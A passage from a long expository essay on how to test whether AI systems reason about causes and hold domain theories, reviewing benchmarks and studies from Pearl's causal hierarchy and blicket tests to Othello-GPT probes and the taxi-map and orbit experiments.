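The adjusted figures are almost exactly the raw ones swapped round, and A is the better treatment.

This calculation assumes that stone size affects both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and that no other variable does. No one can confirm this from the table. Suppose instead that doctors had assigned the treatments at random and measured the stones a week later, and that B worked partly by shrinking them. Adjusting for stone size would then hide part of B's benefit. The right comparison would use the raw figures, which favor B, so the same numbers can support opposite decisions depending on how they were produced.

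An examiner could give a system both stories. If it adjusts for stone size in both, it has learned a standard solution to a famous puzzle and is not using the causal information in the question.

### What experiments leave open

Experiments would show which kidney-stone treatment cures more people, but they would not settle every question about individual patients. For example, let X be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. Separate fair coin flips determine X and U, a background variable that nobody can measure.

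Suppose X is 1 if a patient is treated, Y is 1 if the patient survives, and U is a trait of the patient that is either 0 or 1. In one world, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect. In another, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 only when exactly one of X and U is 1. In this second world, the treatment saves every patient with U = 0 and kills every patient with U = 1.

| X | U | Y if Y = U | After changing X | Y if Y = X xor U | After changing X |
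|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An observer sees the same thing in both worlds, because each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. A randomised trial also gives the same result in both. Half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) is one half whatever x is.

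Suppose a patient received the treatment and died, so X = 1 and Y = 0. If Y = U, then U = 0 and the patient would have died anyway. If Y = X xor U, then U = 1 and the patient would have survived without the treatment, so the treatment caused the death. A larger trial could not show which is true, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. A blood test could, but only by measuring the background variable U.

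Bareinboim and colleagues use an almost identical example to introduce their causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the three levels remain distinct for almost every structural causal model. That is, observations do not determine all the answers about interventions, and experiments do not determine all the answers about counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

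In exceptional cases, experiments can answer every counterfactual question. For example, they can do so if X is a coin flip and Y always copies X. Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention, because any set of observations also fits a different causal model in which at least one intervention has a different effect. If two causal models fit the data equally well, more computation on the same data will not show which is right.

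Under the theorem, people or machines can still draw causal conclusions from lower-level data, but they must add assumptions, as in the kidney-stone calculation. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) notes that some assumptions are strong enough to recover a whole causal model from observation alone. For instance, it is enough to assume together that all effects are linear, that the noise does not follow a bell curve and that no hidden factor affects two variables at once. However, the paper proves that any assumption that would generally yield counterfactuals from experiments is impossible to verify statistically, even if the order in which the variables occur is known.

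Human scientists work under the same restriction, so the theorem alone can't show that machines reason about causes worse than people do. Any difference would have to come from what information each has and how well each uses it.

### The case against learning from data alone

In 2018 Pearl argued that no amount of observed data can answer questions about interventions, and that changing a system's objective doesn't help as long as the objective refers only to the data. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could predict the effects of banning cigarettes unless it had encountered that intervention before. He proposed equipping machines with explicit causal models.

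The argument works for a program trained on a table of hospital records, but it is much weaker for a language model, whose training text includes reports of experiments. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which sides with Pearl, calls this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. A researcher can learn that temperature falls with altitude by analysing measurements taken in many cities and mountain ranges, while a reader can learn it from an encyclopaedia. The encyclopaedia supplies the causal assumption that, according to the theorem, the measurements alone lack.

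"Causal Parrots" (Zečević et al., 2023) argues that a language model learns correlations between statements of causal fact. The paper formalises this with a "meta" causal model, whose variables are themselves facts about other causal models. It conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained a correlation of this kind, and the model is reciting causal knowledge like a parrot. Because training text can be false, the model will repeat causal errors just as fluently.

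Zečević and colleagues say that language models "cannot be causal", but their own definition counts a system as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right causal fact, wherever the fact came from. A model that only repeats what people have written about altitude can therefore be causal about altitude. People also learn most of what they know about medicine or the climate from others, so getting a causal fact from text is hardly a deficit in itself. The useful part of the claim is its prediction that language models will do well on causal relations that people have written about and badly on new ones.

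### Learning to experiment without experimenting

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether that prediction has to come true. They asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments, and then discover something new by running its own.

Their formal argument supposes that the training data show an expert who first intervenes on each variable in a system in turn, then uses the results to reach a goal. The experimental phase is easy to imitate because it is a fixed sequence of actions. If the agent repeats it on an unfamiliar system, the results will contain all the information needed to work out the causes, so the agent can in principle act well in the second phase. This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem because the agent obtains data about interventions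 when it runs the experiments.

To see whether agents do this in practice, Lampinen and colleagues built a small environment with five variables, A to E. A program generated a new set of causal links for every episode. The agent could intervene five times, enough to try each variable once, and then had to make a specified variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the tests.

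The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether a simpler strategy could explain this, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched any of these. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on only those, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen in training.

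The same paper reports a test of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model could apply the strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

These results refute the claim that passive training can never produce a general causal skill, but they do not show that ordinary web text produces one. The agent in the five-variable environment had an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations, and Chinchilla needed explanations in its prompt. The agent also had to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough. A chatbot can intervene if it can run code or control laboratory equipment, but not if it can only answer from what it has already learned.

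### What robust behaviour requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that an agent whose choices stay close to optimal across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent is perfectly optimal.

The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must bet on whether Y will be 1 or 0, and earns one point for a correct bet. An observer wants to know p, the agent's implied value for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The observer tells the agent that X will be set to 1, and that Y will then be left alone with probability q and otherwise forced to 0. The chance that Y = 1 is now q × p, so an optimal agent bets on 1 only if q × p is greater than one half. The observer gradually raises q until the agent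 switches its bet to 1. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

An agent that isn't quite optimal reveals p less precisely. Betting on the wrong side loses |2qp − 1| points on average. If the agent may lose up to 0.05 points, it could switch its bet anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, and the observer would place p between about 0.76 and 0.84. A smaller allowed loss gives a more precise estimate. By asking enough such questions about enough variables, the observer can reconstruct the causal links as well as the probabilities.

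The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's choice affects its reward but not the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis without yet treating anyone.
- No single choice is best under every change, since otherwise the agent could ignore its surroundings.
- The agent learns what change has taken place.
- The agent does well under a very wide range of changes, including random mixtures of them.

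A few specially balanced environments are also exceptions, much as in the hierarchy theorem.

The theorem implies that a system without an adequate causal model of its surroundings must do badly under some change to them, even if it is superhuman while conditions stay the same. For example, the network that classified skin lesions partly by the presence of a ruler would become less accurate if doctors began to put rulers in every photograph. A savant-like system could pass every test drawn from familiar conditions, so the examiner has to change the conditions deliberately.

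A system that does stay close to optimal under all these changes has learned more than correlations. But its causal model may be implicit in its choices, and it may be unable to describe that model. The theorem also covers interventions but not counterfactuals, so an agent could satisfy it without being able to tell the two coin worlds apart. Nobody has shown that any chatbot meets the theorem's demanding standard, but a chatbot that fails a few unfamiliar questions may still have a causal model that is wrong in places.

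### Early tests of language models

The first tests of chatbots broadly fitted the parrot prediction. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing in March 2023. It did well on questions that drew on common knowledge, such as what happens to a glass of water balanced on someone's head if the person steps quickly sideways. It also handled a medical question in which they had replaced the word "shoulder" with a description of the muscles near the collarbone. It could not reliably work out from two columns of climate data which variable caused the other, and it could not choose the 100 dealers out of 1,000 whose membership of a loyalty scheme would raise revenue most.

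Those failures are weak evidence about whether GPT-4 was savant-like. Zhang and colleagues call this last kind of task hard or impossible for people, so an ordinary adult would have failed too.

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more optimistic in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Given the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, GPT-4-based methods picked the cause correctly 97 per cent of the time. They scored 92 per cent on a set of everyday "what if" questions and 86 per cent at identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short stories. But a system that has read about altitude and temperature can pick the cause from the names alone, without inferring anything from data. Vervoort and Nikolaev report in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) that other researchers also thought the data set was too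 small and overstated the models' ability.

Corr2Cause, another test from 2023, by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, uses variable names such as A, B and C, which give no hints about what causes what. Each question describes correlations among up to six variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and that there are no hidden variables. If A caused C and C caused B, then A and B would normally be correlated, and the same is true if C caused both. The remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C. The test consists of deductions like this one, most of them longer.

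Vervoort and Nikolaev report that the models, including GPT-4, did no better than random guessing. GPT-4's F1 score, which rewards accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones, was only about 29 out of 100. Further training on similar questions greatly raised scores, but the trained models failed when the wording and variable names changed. This failure is close to what Zečević and colleagues would expect. The test is also hard for people, since most adults have never studied the rules that link correlations to causes.

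CLadder, published the same year by Jin and a different group of co-authors, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each of its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions presents a causal structure and some probabilities in a short story, much like the kidney-stone problem. Some of the stories contradict common sense or use invented words, so recalled facts are useless or misleading. GPT-4 answered about 62 per cent correctly, where guessing would give about 50. When prompted to write down the causal graph, identify the type of question and then calculate, it answered about 70 per cent correctly.

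The improvement suggests that GPT-4 did poorly partly because it had some of the necessary abilities but did not combine them unless someone laid out the steps. Reasoning models now write out such steps unprompted, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to what these models can do.

### Neuron diagrams

Knowing what would happen under an intervention is not always enough to identify what caused what. Vervoort and Nikolaev based a test on the philosopher David Lewis's neuron diagrams, in which units switch one another on or off. In one diagram, C triggers D, and D triggers E. A would trigger B, and B would also trigger E, but C blocks B. If A and C both switch on, most people say that C caused E. Yet E would have switched on without C, because B would have triggered it. The simplest counterfactual definition, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, therefore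 wrongly implies that C did not cause E.

They wrote out 25 such diagrams in words and asked several models whether the final event occurred and what caused it.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4 got full marks on several cases that philosophers still argue about, but the results are hard to interpret. In one case it got wrong, the rules stated that E would occur unless F did. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F did not occur, then concluded that E could not occur either. Misapplying "unless" is a failure of logic or attention, and not obviously one of causal judgement. GPT-4's answers also became much worse when the diagrams had crossing or interrupted paths, which again may reflect how much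 it had to keep track of.

These results don't show that reasoning training failed to help the last three models, which are all reasoning models. GPT-4 got 13 out of 25 correct, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 32 to 72 per cent. Vervoort and Nikolaev also changed the instructions between the two rounds, telling the later models to give short answers and to name only the earliest causes. They suspect that this hurt o3-mini, though they say they have no compelling explanation. They marked the answers against published intuitions, their own judgement and a new definition of cause that they developed during the work. No group of ordinary adults took the same test, so nobody knows what a normal score would be.

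### Finding out what sets off a machine

Psychologists have a simpler test for which human results are available. In the "blicket" experiments, a person sees several objects and a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The person tries different combinations and then says which objects are blickets. With four objects, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible answers. The rule may also vary between disjunctive, where any one blicket lights up the machine, and conjunctive, where two are needed together.

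Under the conjunctive rule, the machine never lights up for someone who tests the objects one at a time, so they may naturally but wrongly conclude that there are no blickets. To avoid this mistake, they have to think of the less obvious rule and test the objects in pairs.

Lampinen and colleagues cite early work by Eliza Kosoy and colleagues in which an AI agent that imitated recorded behaviour did poorly on a task of this kind. A more sophisticated agent did somewhat better, but only if the experimenters forced it to explore.

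In the 2025 paper *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models the blicket test. The models reliably found disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for them was equally strong. This held across model families, model sizes and prompts, and scores fell further as the task became more complex.

Human adults have the same tendency. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models made inferences like adults, not like children, who are more open to unusual rules. So a language model can reason imperfectly about causes and still be no worse than an ordinary adult. The blicket test is among the most informative causal tests of whether models are "savant-like", and its results count against the label.

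### Reasoning models and the failures that remain

Counterfactuals give the clearest evidence that reasoning models still have a weakness in causal reasoning. Many older "what if" questions state everything the model needs, which turns them into questions about interventions. Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues corrected this in *Executable Counterfactuals*, which uses problems in code and mathematics. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) includes *Executable Counterfactuals* among its tests because that benchmark explicitly requires each step of counterfactual reasoning.

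A problem of this kind might describe a program that adds 3 to its input if a hidden number is above 5, and doubles the input otherwise. Given the input 4, the program prints 7. The model must work out what it would have printed for 10 with the same hidden number. Doubling 4 gives 8, so the hidden number must be above 5, and the answer is 13. In the version that tests only intervention, the problem states the hidden number. Vashishtha and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 25 to 40 per cent when models had to infer the hidden number instead, even for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025.

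So the models could predict the effect of a change but often failed to work backwards from what had happened. This matches the gap between Pearl's second and third levels in the coin example. The models may not have been worse than people at this, since many adults would also find it hard to trace a program backwards.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) cites CounterBench, a 2025 set of formal counterfactual questions on which language models scored close to chance. The paper proposes checking whether a model's answers stay consistent when someone hypothetically changes a cause. Inconsistent answers would show that the model isn't following a single causal model, although consistent answers could still be wrong.

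*The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a model often falls back on real-world facts when a question's premise contradicts what it has learned. For example, a model told to assume that water freezes at 50°C might still answer that a lake at 30°C would not be solid, because 30°C is above the real freezing point. The paper draws this observation from work published in 2025, so it may not hold for the newest models. If it does, it is a better candidate for a savant-like deficit than a low score on Corr2Cause or CounterBench, because an ordinary adult can follow the lake question without training. It would also support the parrot charge, since learned facts would be overriding the causal information in the question.

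*METER* (2026) makes Pearl's three levels easier to compare by asking questions at all three about the same passage. When separate benchmarks test the levels, a model may score lower on counterfactuals than on interventions simply because the subject matter is harder. Each of *METER*'s 4,145 passages has one question per level, with five possible answers to each, so guessing gives 20 per cent. In a medical passage, a model might have to infer that opening a blocked artery would restore blood flow. If scores on the same passages fall from one level to the next, the type of question is a likelier explanation than the topic.

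Of the failures seen in 2023, the inability to apply formal rules is the least likely to have persisted. Adjusting for stone size and deducing causes from a list of correlations both involve following explicit rules, and GPT-6 Astra can solve research problems in mathematics that require far more of this. A system that can run code could also use a causal inference program for the calculation. However, Astra's mathematics scores are only indirect evidence about its causal reasoning, and the scores quoted above are all from models released in 2025 or earlier.

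Mathematical skill matters less to whether a model sticks to a false premise it has been given, thinks of an unusual rule or chooses the right experiment. An examiner testing Astra should therefore focus on those tasks. The examiner should also give them to a sample of ordinary adults, because the blicket results show how much that comparison can change the verdict.

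## Testing whether a system has a theory of a domain

A system might correctly identify which of two kidney-stone treatments works better without having a connected account of how kidneys work. Such an account is a domain theory, a set of entities and laws that explains a whole domain. It covers cases nobody has seen, predicts the effects of interventions and can be used for many tasks.

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity does all of this. Its entities are bodies with masses and positions, and its law is F = G m₁m₂ / r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law gives the orbit of a new comet and the path of a cannonball. We can also use it to work out what would happen if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit moves at a speed v such that v² = GM / r, where M is the Sun's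 mass, and it escapes once v² reaches 2GM / r. Halving M lowers this threshold to the planet's current v², so the planet would just escape. Johannes Kepler had earlier found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predict positions very well, but we can't use them to work out what would happen if the Sun's mass changed.

### Where the idea comes from

In AI, the idea goes back to explanation-based learning, which Tom Mitchell and two colleagues set out in 1986. Their program starts with a domain theory and learns from a single example. Suppose the theory says that an object can safely rest on anything heavier than itself, that weight is volume times density, and that an end table weighs 5 units. Given one example of a red box resting on an end table, the program proves that the arrangement is safe and keeps only the facts the proof used. The proof doesn't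 use colour, so the program learns that any object can safely rest on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. A learner without the theory might need many examples to learn that colour doesn't matter. The drawback is that a person has to write the theory first.

According to the "theory theory" of child development, children build and revise theories much as scientists do. In the 1980s Susan Carey told children about an unfamiliar internal organ. Four-year-olds who heard that people have it often concluded that dogs do too, but those who heard that dogs have it seldom concluded that people do. Older children generalised more evenly in both directions. Carey thought the younger children understood animals by comparing them with people, while the older ones had a theory of living things. Alison Gopnik, who introduced the blicket machine with David Sobel, applied the same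 view to how children learn about causes.

In 2009 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave the idea a mathematical form. In their account, a theory specifies which kinds of objects exist, which causal links between them are possible, and how those links work. The learner then uses probability to choose among the possibilities the theory allows.

For example, suppose that a third of all objects are blickets and that one blicket is enough to light the machine. Someone puts objects A and B on it together, and it lights. Before the test, the chance that at least one of them is a blicket is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so the light raises the probability that B is a blicket from 1/3 to (1/3) / (5/9) = 0.6. Then A lights the machine alone. This explains the first result, so B's probability falls back to 1/3, although nobody has tested B again. A learner that only counted how often B appeared with the light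 would not change its estimate.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A program can predict almost perfectly while knowing nothing about its domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random without looking at the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

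Legal moves reveal little about the board here. Each column holds 1,000 discs, so a board with an empty third column and a board with one disc there allow the same next moves. Their legal moves differ only after 999 more discs have gone into that column, when the first board has room for one more and the second has none. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that some sequence of moves will distinguish any two different states in a system of this kind, but the sequence may be very long. An examiner therefore has to compare longer continuations, look inside the model or give it a different task.

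### Looking for a board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a small language model called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, players trap lines of each other's discs to flip their colour. The model received only lists of the squares on which players had placed discs, with no board and no rules, and learned to predict the next move. After it had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The model had not simply memorised the games, because when Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, it still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

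They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

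These probes were nonlinear, so they might have partly reconstructed the board themselves. Simple linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this concern by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. Linear probes worked with these labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

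*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), however, describes the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board as weak, and cites an analysis that found a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules for particular patterns. Even so, Othello-GPT is good evidence that learning to predict moves can lead a network to represent a board it was never shown. But a record of where the discs are is only part of a theory, and a probe does not reveal whether the model could use that record for another task. Probing also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside examiners of commercial chatbots usually lack.

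### Checking the map behind taxi directions

An examiner can also test for a theory by comparing a model's outputs. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues converted taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions such as "east, north, north" and trained networks to predict the next direction. The true theory is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

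All three networks almost always chose a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. To test whether the networks had a consistent map, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of different routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. A network with a consistent map should allow the same onward directions after both routes. They also took pairs that differ in corner or destination and checked whether the network identified the directions that were possible after one route but not the other.

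| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same situation recognised | Differences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with varied lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The map drawn from the third network's directions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

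The weak maps mattered when journeys included detours. When detours replaced 1 per cent of turns at random, the first network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent of turns, it fell below 10 per cent. The network trained on random routes still completed 97 per cent of journeys when detours replaced half its turns.

That network had far more training data than the first, but the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The second network had 14 times as much data as the first and was as large as the third, yet it was no better than the first at recognising the same situation. Random routes include the wrong turns and recoveries that efficient routes leave out, so they show what happens after an unusual action.

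### Testing how a model generalises

The same research group later developed a test that asks whether a model can apply its supposed theory to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call it an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some general rules over others when the examples fit several. For a board game, the probe works as follows:

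1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model a little further on a small set of move sequences, each with the label of the position it leads to.
3. Ask the model to label new sequences.
4. Repeat with many different sets of labels.

If the model generalises by position, two sequences that lead to the same position should get the same label every time. Sequences that lead to different positions should often get different labels. Two scores measure this:

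R = P(same prediction | same position)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions)

Both scores are needed, because a model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R and a D of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Their Othello network, an ordinary transformer like most language models, scored about 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D, although 99.9 per cent of its top moves were legal.

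The network often treated different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests it kept the board information needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

The information the network kept was still useful for another task. After further training, the network identified which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical network that had never learned to predict moves. A model can therefore score poorly on the probe and still have learned something general.

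### The orbit experiment

The best-known use of the probe tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin much like a word. They then trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these units to predict the next position.

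The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always predicts the previous position.

In Newton's theory, a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities involved. Vafa and colleagues therefore further trained the network on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities. The network generalised badly, giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

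They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. When they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from about 10,000 simulated solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five laws did not include distance.

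As a check, Vafa and colleagues repeated the search with a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were good enough to find it.

The strange formulas do not by themselves show that the network used those rules. A formula search always returns a formula, and this one could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. It would therefore build an odd formula from badly wrong predictions, however the network made them. The more important result is that no single law fit the predictions across samples.

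*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin began with a random internal code, so the network had to learn which bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and a network that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues instead used exact coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The resulting network predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to the past positions, as Kepler did.

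They then let the network see only the most recent positions, and report that it developed an internal representation of force. Newton's laws suggest why this might help. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t, and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse and extend it, but if it is given only two, the easiest way to predict the third is to work out the acceleration.

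So a transformer can represent forces if its design favors doing so. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the answer when they restricted the transformer to the recent past, and the idea that only the recent past matters is part of Newton's theory. The sun's pull at a given distance is also the same in every system of their simplified orbit data, so a network could not learn from those data how force depends on the sun's mass.

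### Do small networks tell us about large ones?

The orbit experiment may reveal little about large language models, because its network was small and trained only on coordinates. GPT-3 had about 1,600 times as many parameters, and newer models have also been trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues could not train commercial models further, so they ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading reasoning models of 2025. Each prompt gave a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. The prompt described the planet's orbit around the sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

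Under Newton's law, the force multiplied by the squared distance should be constant within one solar system, because the masses do not change. The published example gives a force of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01), where the squared distance is about 728.3, so the product is about 0.0212. Another known point gives the same product. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the force should be 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

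Most of the models' answers were poor, though most adults would also fail this test. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they seem to have failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation hundreds of times. Vafa and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations, and letting the models run code would help to do so.

The earlier taxi study includes a fairer test of large models, in which Vafa and colleagues gave them clues about the seating of three people in three seats. GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 did so only 21 per cent of the time, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so 53 per cent of the time. An ordinary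 adult with pencil and paper could probably do better, though the study did not test any. These models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models, so the test would need to be repeated to judge current systems.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A theory should also connect different uses of the same idea. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it.

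"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write wrong haikus, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A model that can go wrong in ways that people do not may pass those questions without understanding the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the lines did not rhyme.

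Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and failed equally often to edit an example correctly. When the task was to recognise examples, the models were wrong about 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing.

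In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 did no better than average at producing examples and was among the worst at editing them.

Another test asked models to write new questions about a concept, answer them and mark the answers. The models' marks disagreed with the expected result about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that wrongly marks a correct answer has also misapplied the concept. That seems too strict, since a person who understands a concept can still make a careless marking error.

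The study also has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But some classification questions were about whether posts from an online forum showed a particular psychological bias, and people who can define that bias might well disagree about the answers.

### "More with less" or "more with more"

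Krakauer and colleagues think language models lack something more general than a theory of orbits or seating plans, which is the ability to explain many things with a few ideas. They call this intelligence, or doing "more with less", and distinguish it from capability, which means performing tasks well. The inverse square law, for example, describes gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. In their view, nobody has yet shown that language models are more than a huge collection of such capabilities, which would be doing "more with more".

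Kilov argues in *Emergence is Overrated*, a reply from March 2026, that this standard would exclude most human thought. He cites a 1980 experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, where nothing indicated that the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In versions that told people to use the story, between 76 and 100 per cent found at least part of the solution.

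Kilov holds that experts do not rely much on general principles either. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than other players, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players adapt to arbitrary rule changes less easily than weaker players. He argues that experts may look flexible only because they have already met so many variations. If we call such people intelligent, a machine made of millions of specialised parts could be intelligent too.

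The evidence shows that people often fail to carry ideas from one domain to another, but it is less informative about whether they have theories within a domain. A chess master whose memory suffers when the pieces are placed at random still knows how every piece moves, whereas the taxi networks failed at the equivalent task of identifying which streets exist. Kilov also accepts that scientific unifications such as the inverse square law are cases of doing more with less, so his disagreement with Krakauer and colleagues is mainly about how common such thinking is and whether intelligence requires it.

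An examiner can compare a system with ordinary adults without settling what intelligence requires. Few adults have a theory of orbital mechanics or game theory, so the more useful tests would cover subjects in which they do have working theories, such as how solid objects move, what living things need and why people act as they do. The examiner could ask the system and a group of adults to explain a principle, predict what happens in an unfamiliar case, say what effect a change would have and recognize two descriptions of the same situation. A system that explained the principles as well as the adults but did much worse on the other tasks would have the weak theories that the savant label implies.

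## Testing whether a system can build a new theory

The taxi and orbit experiments tested whether networks had learned theories that people already had. A chatbot can learn Newton's theory from a textbook, but Newton had to create it. A system could therefore have good theories of many domains and still be unable to create a new one.

### Four achievements

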